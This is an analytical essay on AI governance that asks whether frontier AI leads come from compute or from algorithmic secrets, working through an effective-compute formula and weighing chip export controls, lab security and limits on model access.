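# Secrets or scale: what the source of frontier AI leads means for governance

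## What a lead in AI is made of

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. Most frontier models come from a few American companies. The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of dozens of tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen models in turn set a new high on the index, all from Google DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have followed some months behind. A follower is a developer that reaches a capability after the leader has shown it, and the lead is the number of months a rival needs to match what the leader can already do.

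Observers disagree about where these leads come from. Some credit compute, the computing power that companies use to develop and run AI models. Others credit algorithmic secrets, meaning unpublished methods, training recipes or research results that yield more capability from the same compute. Still others doubt that any lead lasts long, whatever its source. The answer matters to governments because they can restrict chips, guard laboratories or limit access to finished models, and each measure affects a lead differently.

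### How developers make a frontier model

Building a model begins with pre-training. A model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. The developer runs text through it, has it predict each next token (a word or part of a word), and adjusts the numbers slightly after every batch of text to improve its predictions. The numbers at the end of training are the model's weights, and anyone who has them can run a copy of the model on suitable hardware.

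Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A common approximation is six operations per weight per token, so a model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens of text would need about 6×10^24 FLOP. The largest training run Epoch AI has estimated, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP.

The choice of training text matters a good deal. A public collection from 2019 held only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, about 9 billion tokens (Patel and Han, 2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*). By 2025 the makers of such collections were drawing on the whole web and training a separate program to predict which pages would improve a model.

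Post-training turns this text predictor into something useful. Developers train the model further on examples of instructions carried out well, and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models", which OpenAI introduced in September 2024 and which work through a problem at length before answering. Reinforcement learning needs tasks with checkable answers, and companies buy many of these from contractors.

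The developer then runs the model for users, a stage called inference. A single answer takes little compute, but serving millions of users takes whole data centres. The same chips could train the next model or run experiments to test new methods, so a company with few chips has to cut back on at least one of these uses.

### What a rival may lack

Chips are the easiest advantage to see and to withhold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that a chip can do only a fixed amount of work at a time, so while one company uses it another cannot. Officials can count chips and look up their performance. Supply is also concentrated, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. But a developer can use chips without importing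 them by renting remote access to a data centre abroad.

A company can keep a method private, but once it is out, it is easy to copy and impossible to recall. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. The people who developed a method also know it, so they take it with them when they change jobs, even if they take no files. Staff are an advantage in themselves, but one that is hard to measure because citation counts are a poor guide to who is productive. Civil liberties rightly limit what a state can do about where researchers work.

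A lead in data can come partly from spending, as with chips, and partly from secrets, as with methods. Much of the raw text is open to everybody, but selecting it takes skill, and a company can keep its selection process secret. Any company with the money can commission new material. Surge AI, a contractor for this work, has reported revenue of over $1 billion.

A model's weights are the finished product, stored in a file. Anyone who copies them has the model, without needing the chips that trained it or understanding how its makers did it. Sastry and colleagues warn that hackers or insiders could steal the weights of models that companies keep private. Some developers give this advantage away by releasing open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. A rival can also obtain part of a model's capability without its weights through distillation, which means training another model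 on its outputs. Unauthorised distillation breaks the provider's terms and often involves false accounts. US companies, which lose sales to the copies, call it a "distillation attack".

### Effective compute

To compare chips with methods one needs a common unit, and researchers use compute for this as well. Suppose a new training recipe reaches the same test score as an old one with a quarter of the FLOP. The new recipe is then four times as efficient, and a developer who uses it is in the same position as one who has four times the compute and the old recipe. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay by the researcher Anson Ho, gives the standard definition of effective compute as the product of the two:

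E = C × A

where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the methods that use it. Ho's example of A at work is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much training compute as the much older GPT-3 and does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

A lead in months follows from this with one more step. If a follower's effective compute grows by a factor g each year, then after t years it has multiplied by g to the power t. The follower draws level with the leader's present position when that factor equals the present ratio between them. Solving for t:

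lead in years = log(E leader / E follower) / log(yearly growth of E)

A leader with 10 times its rival's compute and 4 times its efficiency has 40 times the effective compute. If compute grows 5-fold and efficiency 3-fold each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, so the lead is log 40 / log 15 = 1.36 years, or about 16 months. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, this lead splits into about 10 months from chips (log 10 / log 15) and about 6 from secrets (log 4 / log 15).

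The ratios of 10 and 4 are illustrations. Outsiders can estimate a compute ratio from chip purchases and the size of data centres, but they can only infer an efficiency ratio from results, because it depends on methods that companies keep secret. Only unshared efficiency gains add to the lead. If the leader publishes a method and the follower adopts it, A rises for both and the lead doesn't change.

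### How fast compute and efficiency grow

The figure for compute is fairly firm. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. That is a doubling every 5.2 months. Developers achieved this by using more chips, better chips and longer training runs. Most of the growth comes from higher spending. The same dashboard shows training costs rising 3.5-fold a year and computing performance per dollar rising by about half, which together give growth close to 5-fold. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found slower growth in cost, 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with chips among the largest expenses. If effective compute grew 12-fold or 18-fold a year instead of 15-fold, the 16-month lead in the example would become 18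 or 15 months, which hardly matters.

The 3-fold figure for efficiency comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gathered the scores of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. They fitted an equation that predicts a model's score from its size, training data and date, and used the effect of the date to estimate the improvement in methods. The compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), so efficiency improved a little under 3-fold a year. This estimate covers only pre-training.

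Later estimates are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put models on a single scale of capability and estimated about 6-fold a year, with a range from 1 to 50. Google DeepMind, which has an interest in how progress is measured, funded the work, and two of its researchers are co-authors. In the newsletter essay, Ho's best guess, now including post-training, is around 10-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, though he adds that the number might change from one day to the next.

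Patel and Han's experiments gave a much lower estimate. They trained small models pairing each year's published recipe with each year's public data, and found a gain of only 1.57-fold a year. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, about fifty million times less than Grok 4, and they expect many gains to appear only at larger scale. Still, the result is a reason to read A as "methods and data". Ho and colleagues also treated it that way in 2024, because their equation could not separate cleaner data from better use of it.

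### Where the formula breaks down

The length of the lead depends heavily on which of these estimates is used. In the example, the lead is 13 months if efficiency grows 6-fold a year, 11 months if it grows 10-fold, and about 21 months if it grows 1.57-fold. Chips account for 62% of the lead in every case, because the split depends only on the ratios of 10 and 4. The disagreement over growth rates therefore matters for judging how long a lead will last, but has little bearing on whether it rests on compute or on secrets.

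A more awkward problem with the 3-fold estimate is that its equation lets efficiency depend only on the date, so every laboratory in a given month is treated as equally efficient. Ho calls this "clearly false" in the essay, and reports a criticism by the economist Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. This is a serious defect for the study of leads, because the best-known estimate of progress in methods assumes that no laboratory has better methods than another.

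The formula also gives a stable lead only if both sides grow equally fast. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* found that compute grew 4- to 5-fold a year both across the field and for the top models within leading companies, which offers some support for equal growth among the leaders. A follower that cannot buy enough chips would fall further behind. If its compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, with efficiency still growing 3-fold, it would need 22 months to reach the leader's present position. A year later, it would need 26 months to reach the position the leader held by then.

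Multiplying C by A treats them as separate, but they may not be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM at several scales. The transformer's advantage grew with the compute in use, from about 8-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one, and by extrapolation to 352-fold at the training budgets of 2023. The last figure is a long extrapolation from models with under 30 million weights. If the pattern holds generally, the same secret helps a company with more chips more, and a company with few chips may never notice that a method works, because its benefit is small in small tests. However, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pre-training methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3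 and estimated that developers could have found half of them with no more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, although the needs of the resource-intensive methods doubled every year. Some of A therefore comes from C, but nobody knows how much. If half of the leader's efficiency advantage (on the logarithmic scale) came from having more compute for experiments, chips would account for 13 of the 16 months instead of 10.

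The formula leaves out weights and distillation. A distilled model needs little training compute of its own because the compute-heavy training went into the larger model it learns from, so it looks remarkably efficient. Ho notes that distillation does not let a developer surpass the capabilities of existing models on the same budget.

### Which policy acts on which part

*The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) lists the tools of those who want to keep advanced AI within a small group of allies: licences for chips, large computing clusters and model weights, and limits on what Americans may do for AI projects abroad. The table adds other tools in use or under discussion.

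| Instrument | What it does | Part of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Require a government licence to sell advanced AI chips, or the machines that make them, to certain countries | Follower's C |
| Rules on remote access | Restrict the renting of chips in data centres abroad | Follower's C |
| Compute thresholds | Attach legal duties to a model or its developer above a set amount of training compute | C, as a trigger for duties; the ratio stays the same |
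| Lab security | Keeps weights and algorithmic secrets from theft, leaks and departing staff | Leader's A, and weights |
| Deemed-export rules | Treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export | Leader's A, through staff |
| Limits on US persons | Bar Americans from supporting certain work abroad | Follower's C and A, through staff |
| Controls on weights | Require a licence to send weights abroad, or restrict open release | Finished models |
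| Limits on access to models | Block false accounts and suspicious use | Distillation |

In the worked example, a chip control that doubled the leader's compute advantage, from 10-fold to 20-fold, would add about 3 months to the lead. A leak of everything the leader knows would remove about 6 months. Theft of the weights would immediately erase the full lead of about 16 months for that model, but the thief would still have a tenth of the leader's chips and a quarter of its efficiency when training the next one.

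## The case that leads rest on compute

The fullest statement of this case is *2028* (2026), an essay on the rivalry between the United States and China by Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers for customers. Anthropic accepts that talent, data and better methods all matter, but holds that "each of those inputs is irrelevant if the compute is insufficient". It argues that Chinese laboratories have world-class researchers and plenty of data and energy, but trail because they lack chips and the money to buy them. The evidence for some steps of this argument is much better than for others.

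### More compute, better models

The argument starts from scaling laws, the finding that a model's performance improves smoothly and predictably as developers raise its training compute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, illustrates this with made-up numbers in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Each tenfold increase brings the same improvement, so the gap between two developers depends on the ratio of their compute. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute stays one step behind however large both budgets become.

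Researchers have measured this step better than any other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites a correlation of over 95% between a model's compute and its scores on standard benchmarks, and reports that scaling laws have held across fifteen orders of magnitude. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and at the time of publication Wang ran Scale AI, which sells training data. Newer models have both more compute and better methods, and either could raise the scores, so experiments that vary only compute are more convincing than this correlation.

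Anthropic goes further and claims that most past gains in capability came from using more compute. The growth rates in the previous section allow a rough check. If compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, compute accounts for 59% of the growth in effective compute. If efficiency grows 6-fold, the share is 47%, and at 10-fold it is 41%. So the claim holds on the best-known estimate of efficiency growth but not on the later, higher ones.

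### How a chip lead becomes a lead in methods

Amodei calls a gain in efficiency a "compute multiplier". He says every frontier company regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes about 2x and very occasionally about 10x. Because smarter models are so valuable, companies put the savings into training them and spend as much as before or more. Training costs have kept rising while methods improved, which fits this description.

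Anthropic therefore describes better methods as "a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". But in the formula E = C × A, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips and ten times its efficiency matches the leader, so a method can substitute for chips as long as the leader doesn't have it. Anthropic's claim depends on the leader having good methods too, either because they spread or because the leader finds more of them.

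The leader can be expected to find more because discovery takes experiments, and experiments take chips. Amodei points out that both DeepSeek and the American companies own far more chips than their headline training runs need, and use the rest to develop ideas. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues in *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) that the country with the most compute can train models, deploy them and run the experiments behind new methods. It expects this to produce "a self-reinforcing cycle". Anthropic expects the cycle to strengthen as AI models do more of the research, because research labour will then run on chips too.

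Nobody has measured how strong this effect is, and Anthropic offers an argument for it and no data. A single number, b, can stand for what is missing. Suppose that the leader's advantage in efficiency equals its advantage in compute raised to the power b:

A leader / A follower = (C leader / C follower)^b

If b is 0, extra chips produce no extra methods. If b is 0.3, a 10-fold advantage in chips gives a 2-fold advantage in methods. If b is 0.6, it gives the 4-fold advantage in the previous section's example, and all 16 months of that lead come from chips. Doubling the leader's compute advantage would then add about 5 months to the lead instead of 3, once the extra experiments had produced new methods.

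The evidence on b is mixed. Barnett estimates that developers could have found half of a set of published methods with eight chips or fewer, which suggests a low value. Gundlach and colleagues find that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, which suggests a higher one.

### Serving users, and the size of the chip gap

Serving users competes with training for the same chips. Anthropic adds that revenue from customers pays for the next round of chips, and that Chinese developers lack both the revenue and the hardware. It quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying controlled US chips "huge, really huge". Executives who want to buy chips have a reason to say this, but the constraint is simple arithmetic and few people dispute it.

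In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. The gap in computing power is wider because the American chips are faster, but the count leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, a leading Chinese chip designer, produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls.

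CSIS warns against reading too much into national chip totals, because a country needs only one laboratory with enough chips in one place. It judged that China could already match the largest American training cluster of the time, about 100,000 chips, and perhaps build clusters several times larger. It thinks controls will constrain China later, once a single frontier model needs millions of chips, which it expects by 2030. Amodei also thought in 2025 that controls would matter most at the scale of millions of chips, but he expected that scale in 2026 or 2027.

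The compute case predicts that the gap will widen as training runs grow, so it is compatible with a small gap today and hard to test until those larger runs happen. It would be seriously weakened if American companies trained models on millions of chips and Chinese developers without such clusters still kept pace.

### Chips and enriched uranium

If leads rest on chips, governments can act on them, because chips, unlike ideas, are physical, countable and made by few companies. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Amodei argues that scale also helps enforcement, since smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, and a million chips may be physically hard to move in secret.

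Hendrycks and colleagues propose to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Both are made by a difficult industrial process, and the amount of compute affects what an AI system can do, just as the amount of fissile material affects a bomb's yield. Under their scheme, which borrows from nuclear safeguards, sellers would need a licence that names the chips and the recipient, and even trusted buyers would have to report every resale or move. Inspectors would check the chips on site against the declared stock, using tamper-evident cameras to help, and would verify the disposal of old chips.

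In one respect chips are easier to control than uranium, because manufacturers can design safeguards into them. A chip could estimate its location from how long signals take to arrive from known landmarks, and shut down if it were in the wrong country. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that such features would reduce smuggling without ending it. Companies replace their chips often, so each new generation could carry better safeguards.

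The analogy with uranium fails in other respects. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given AI capability halves about every eight months, whereas the amount of uranium a bomb needs doesn't shrink much from year to year. At that rate, a capability that takes 80,000 chips today would take 10,000 in two years. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, puts the fall in cost at about 10-fold within roughly 12 months. People can also use chips remotely from another continent, which isn't possible with uranium. Chip controls can therefore delay access to a capability but can't prevent it permanently.

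A delay is enough for a government that wants a lead. It is less useful to Hendrycks and colleagues, who mainly want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small pariah states. They oppose an American bid for a monopoly on advanced AI and would encourage China to guard its own chips.

Amodei has used the nuclear comparison more aggressively. In January 2026, as Washington moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, he said the decision was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). He was criticising one of his own backers, since Nvidia is a major investor in Anthropic (Semafor, *Anthropic*, 2026), but he was also opposing sales that would help his Chinese competitors. His later *Policy on the AI Exponential* is more measured. It likens current AI models to cars, aeroplanes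 and drugs, and reserves the comparison with nuclear materials for systems that may come later. That makes it hard to see why selling the chips that run today's models would be like selling nuclear weapons.

### The policies that follow

The most direct policy is to restrict what the follower can buy and build. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines, including the servicing of older machines that Chinese factories already own. It also wants to stop Chinese companies from using controlled chips remotely. The company cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on controlled US chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which the law allows because it covers chip sales but not rentals. The House of Representatives passed a bill to change this in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

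Domestic compute thresholds follow from the same premise. If capability tracks compute, regulators can identify which models deserve scrutiny before anyone has tested them. Amodei proposes that an independent body test every model above a threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release. Ball objects that many existing thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, a problem for any rule of this kind.

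Rival governments can also verify each other's compute, because inspectors can count chips, whereas neither side can check what the other's researchers know. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites can easily spot an undeclared data centre. CSIS is less sure, suggesting that China could hide large clusters at sites that already use a lot of power, such as aluminium smelters.

Export controls and a chip-counting agreement may also interfere with each other. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the US to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". When he made a similar proposal that September, China's commerce ministry attacked it, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. A chip-counting agreement needs China's consent, and the controls give China a reason to hide how many chips it has.

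### Anthropic's two scenarios

In *2028*, Anthropic sets out two futures. In the first, the United States and its allies stop chip smuggling, close off remote access and disrupt unauthorised distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and the lead is growing, so China doesn't get the capabilities that American laboratories release that year until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the loopholes stay open or Washington loosens its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through lower-cost markets because many buyers will accept something cheaper that is nearly as good.

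Anthropic says it "may be possible" to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months but shows no calculation behind the range. Its plausibility can be checked with the formula for a lead, using the 11-fold compute advantage that Anthropic cites and assuming that effective compute grows 15-fold a year on both sides.

| Assumption | Lead |
|---|---|
| 11-fold advantage in compute, equal methods | about 11 months |
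| 11-fold in compute, 4-fold in methods | about 17 months |
| The same, but efficiency grows 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold | just under 12 months |
| 11-fold in compute, 4-fold in methods, but the follower's compute grows only 2.2-fold a year | about 24 months |

So chips alone get close to the bottom of Anthropic's range, and reaching the top requires both better methods and a follower whose compute grows much more slowly than the leader's. The arithmetic also assumes that the 11-fold national advantage carries over to individual training runs, which CSIS doubts. It also leaves out distillation, which lets a follower shorten the lead without matching either advantage. Anthropic partly answers this by arguing that distillation also takes a minimum amount of compute, so chip controls would hinder it.

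Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down by "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities would allow safety research that could greatly reduce the risks. He wants companies to slow down together, in a way that keeps the American lead. If the United States slowed down alone for that long, it could lose its entire lead of 12 to 24 months.

### Does scarcity breed efficiency?

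The best-known objection is that the follower learns to do more with less compute under chip controls. DeepSeek seemed to prove this in January 2025, when it released R1, a reasoning model about as good as OpenAI's o1, a little over four months after o1 appeared. The company said that training the underlying model cost about $6 million. CSIS thinks compute-efficient methods are China's obvious response, because a big enough breakthrough would make chip controls less relevant.

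Amodei replies that DeepSeek's efficiency was roughly in line with the existing trend. He estimates that the cost of training a model of given quality falls about 4-fold a year and that DeepSeek's base model was about 2-fold behind the American models of a year earlier, so he would expect it to cost about 8 times less to train. R1 was cheap because training by reinforcement learning was new and small sums still bought large gains, which he expected to end as everyone scaled up. The $6 million covered one training run, while the company reportedly owned about 50,000 chips worth around $1 billion, within a factor of two or three of what the major American laboratories had. He concludes that chip scarcity was not the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations.

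The trend figures are his own estimates, and he admits that he can't be sure of the chip count. If he is right about the chips, DeepSeek's success is poor evidence for either side, because we can learn little from it about what a laboratory would achieve under real scarcity. By 2026 Anthropic was making a narrower claim, that Chinese innovations have "so far" not made up for the shortage of compute.

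A similar objection about hardware is that controls push China to build its own chip industry. Anthropic answers that Beijing's major chip programmes began years before the controls. CNAS is more cautious and thinks Chinese investment could eventually produce a supply chain outside American control.

Amodei's remaining reply is that American laboratories will soon use any efficient method DeepSeek finds, and with more chips. This argument holds when the follower publishes its methods, as DeepSeek did. But Anthropic itself observes that Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models proprietary. If they also keep their methods private, a follower's discovery could offset part of the leader's advantage in chips while it stayed secret.

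## The case that leads rest on secrets

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was the first to make this case in full, in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He agreed that chips matter and supported export controls. But he expected American labs to be years ahead of Chinese ones if they could keep their methods secret, and he thought poor security was the most likely reason China would stay competitive.

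### What the secrets are worth in chips

Aschenbrenner estimated that well-guarded secrets could give a laboratory the equivalent of 10 to 100 times as much compute. He started from the trend in efficiency, which he put at about 3.2-fold a year, close to the estimate of Ho and colleagues. He then added gains from "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has, for example by working through a problem in steps. These gains multiply over the years, and a laboratory that kept them to itself would be more efficient than its rivals by the accumulated factor. By comparison, he guessed that US chip controls made compute perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese laboratories.

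If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the formula for a lead converts a 3-fold advantage into about 5 months, a 10-fold advantage into about 10 and a 100-fold advantage into about 20. On his numbers, guarding secrets would add two to four times as much to the lead as chip controls do.

This assumes that the follower discovers almost nothing for itself. If the leader's methods become 3.2 times as efficient each year and the follower's don't improve at all, the leader needs two years of complete secrecy to build a 10-fold advantage and four years to build a 100-fold one. If the follower's own research doubles its efficiency each year, the gap widens only 1.6-fold a year and takes five years to reach 10-fold. Faster progress in methods would shorten these times, but the value of a secret would still depend on how slowly rivals find it.

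He also made an argument that doesn't depend on multiples. Developers were running out of fresh text to train on, and he expected that once they hit this "data wall", even far more compute wouldn't produce a better model. Getting past it would take a new idea, comparable to the one that let DeepMind's AlphaGo improve at Go by playing against itself. A rival without the idea would be stuck, however many chips it had.

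Reasoning models appeared about three months later and are roughly the kind of idea he had in mind, since reinforcement learning lets a model learn from its own attempts. But DeepSeek soon matched OpenAI's o1 and published its own method, so this secret did not keep Chinese developers behind the wall for long.

### Why he thought the laboratories were giving them away

Until a couple of years before Aschenbrenner wrote, developers had published nearly everything, including the transformer and the scaling laws. Companies therefore differed mainly in how much money they had raised and how large their clusters were, which is close to the argument that leads rest on compute. Aschenbrenner expected this to change because the leading laboratories had stopped publishing. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition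 and safety.

The laboratories had stopped publishing but did little to prevent leaks. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers. Researchers talked about the secrets at parties in San Francisco, and a Chinese laboratory could hire any of these researchers for enough money. He predicted that the key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, or by mid-2026.

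The prediction is hard to test. He expected a few American laboratories to pull far ahead of everyone else unless their methods leaked at once, so a large gap would confirm that secrets are valuable and a small one would confirm that they had leaked. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip and AI industries, offers another explanation for a small gap. They write that "nothing stays secret forever" and that rivals work out what the leader is doing from the outside and then copy it.

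The difference matters for policy because a secret lasts until it leaks or rivals work it out. Better security can only delay the leak. If rivals need six months to reverse-engineer a new method, perfect security keeps it exclusive for six months.

### Smaller models that beat larger ones

Some of the best evidence for the importance of methods appeared after Aschenbrenner wrote. OpenAI had used about 100 times as much training compute for each full generation of GPT as for the one before. But in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI judged that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less than GPT-4.5, released that February. GPT-5 still did better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

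Epoch AI attributes this to better post-training methods at OpenAI. Before reasoning models, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With the new methods, a developer could cut pre-training compute roughly 10-fold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that once cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train would now cost $20 million to pre-train and the same $2 million to post-train.

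That is a 9-fold saving, and a company that had the method to itself would gain a lead of about 10 months. The 10-fold figure is rough, because Epoch AI had limited data and the effect varies by benchmark. The comparison also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more total compute than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

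Comparisons between companies also suggest that leads rest on secrets. Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, but its models consistently beat OpenAI's at coding. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

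Meta is the opposite case, with plenty of chips but no lead. Only five companies have been able to spend the billions that a cutting-edge model now costs, and three of them, including Meta, are not succeeding, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). However, Second Thoughts blames dysfunction and leadership changes at Meta, and stolen secrets wouldn't fix either. These cases are good evidence that compute isn't enough, but weaker evidence that secrets make the difference, because talent and management also vary between companies.

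### Post-training and its recipes

Much of the secrecy now concerns post-training, and *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, by Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis, shows what a post-training recipe consists of. Its experiments used reinforcement learning to train open-weight models on coding problems. In two of the runs, the model attempted each problem 16 times, a program tested the results, and training made the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. If all 16 attempts pass or all 16 fail, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

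In a training run with GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, the problems were too easy. The model solved 55% of them on every attempt, and the chips that update its weights were idle 74% of the time. In a run with Alibaba's Qwen3, the problems were slightly too hard. Some attempts also took much longer than others, so the system discarded 60% of the attempts it started. A laboratory that knows which problems to set, in what order, and when to give up on a long attempt will get much more training out of the same chips.

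The basic methods are public. Most open-weight models use some variant of the same published algorithm, and the software Chen and colleagues used is free. The stock of training tasks and the experience of running them at scale remain private. These secrets are harder to steal in a single document, but a researcher who changes jobs takes much of the experience along.

Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the think tank GovAI, reports SemiAnalysis's estimates of how OpenAI and Anthropic together use their compute. Post-training's share rises from about 5% in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's falls from 67% to 7%. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by Kourabi and Patel (2026), also of SemiAnalysis, attributes OpenAI's gains over the preceding 18 months to post-training on a single base model, GPT-4o.

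Supporters of the secrets case can point out that most of the leaders' compute now goes into post-training, the stage whose recipes are least public. But using over half of a company's chips for post-training takes a lot of chips, and Chen and colleagues call scaling reinforcement learning "enormously expensive". Pre-training may also use as much compute as before, even though its share fell from 67% to 7%. If the two companies' total compute grew more than 10-fold over the period, the amount used for pre-training rose. OpenAI alone planned to triple its spending on compute in 2026.

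### Guarding the methods

If leads rest on secrets, the first task is to stop states from stealing them. Aschenbrenner thought companies could protect themselves against ordinary industrial espionage by copying secretive hedge funds, since trading firms keep their advantage even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation. He thought companies would fail against a full effort by Chinese intelligence. He cites a security expert who estimated that China could probably still steal a model's weights after a company ran a crash security programme on its own, and that only something like a government project could bring the probability of theft below 10%.

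He proposed vetting staff strictly and giving each researcher only the information their own work requires. He thought this was feasible because only a few dozen people need the key details of any one breakthrough. In the stricter version, researchers would hold security clearances, work in sealed rooms built for classified material, accept constant monitoring and have much less freedom to leave for another employer. The data centres would have no connection to outside networks and would be guarded like military bases.

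He argued that companies won't do enough of this voluntarily, because each one bears the delay while the whole country shares the benefit. He supposed that security might slow research by 10%. If it slows only efficiency growth, it shortens the leader's lead by about half a month per year, whereas a leak of the 4-fold advantage in the first section's example would shorten it by about 6 months. So moderate security is well worth the delay if it works. The strict version would slow research by far more than 10%, and nobody has measured by how much.

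Vetting based on nationality would also burden more than a third of the top AI researchers in the United States, since Qian reports that 35.7% of them were of Chinese origin in 2025. She also reports that of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. This eases worries about an exodus more than worries about secrets, because a single departure can be enough to pass on a method.

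Aschenbrenner cites nuclear physics as a precedent for limiting publication. In 1940 Enrico Fermi's measurements suggested that graphite could be used in a reactor, and his colleague Leo Szilard persuaded him, with difficulty, not to publish. A few months later the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it wouldn't work. Because Fermi's result was unpublished, the Germans didn't catch the error and turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner considers the mistake that doomed their project.

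Fermi could hide the fact that graphite worked, but an AI company sells access to its results. When OpenAI released o1, every rival learned that training a model to reason at length works, and could start looking for the method. Trading firms can also keep secrets more easily than AI companies, since they never sell their strategies to the public. A fully classified government project could hide results as well as methods, but it would have to give up the customers whose payments fund the chips.

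### Restricting research itself

The same premise leads some people to support a more radical policy. If better methods keep reducing the compute that a dangerous capability requires, a fixed limit on compute will eventually stop working. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, a training run that uses 30,000 chips today would need about 170 in five years. Inspectors can find a cluster of 30,000 chips, but 170 would fit in an ordinary server room. Five years is a long way to extrapolate, but even a much slower trend would force regulators to keep lowering the limit.

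The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, has drawn this conclusion. In 2025 its researchers drafted an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would cap the size of training runs and prohibit research that moves towards superhuman AI or makes the caps harder to verify. MIRI's other work on how to halt AI development includes protecting algorithmic secrets from theft. The catalogue of pre-training methods described in the first section is by Barnett, who works at MIRI, and his result explains the ban on research. If a handful of chips is enough to find many new methods, limits on compute won't stop people from finding them.

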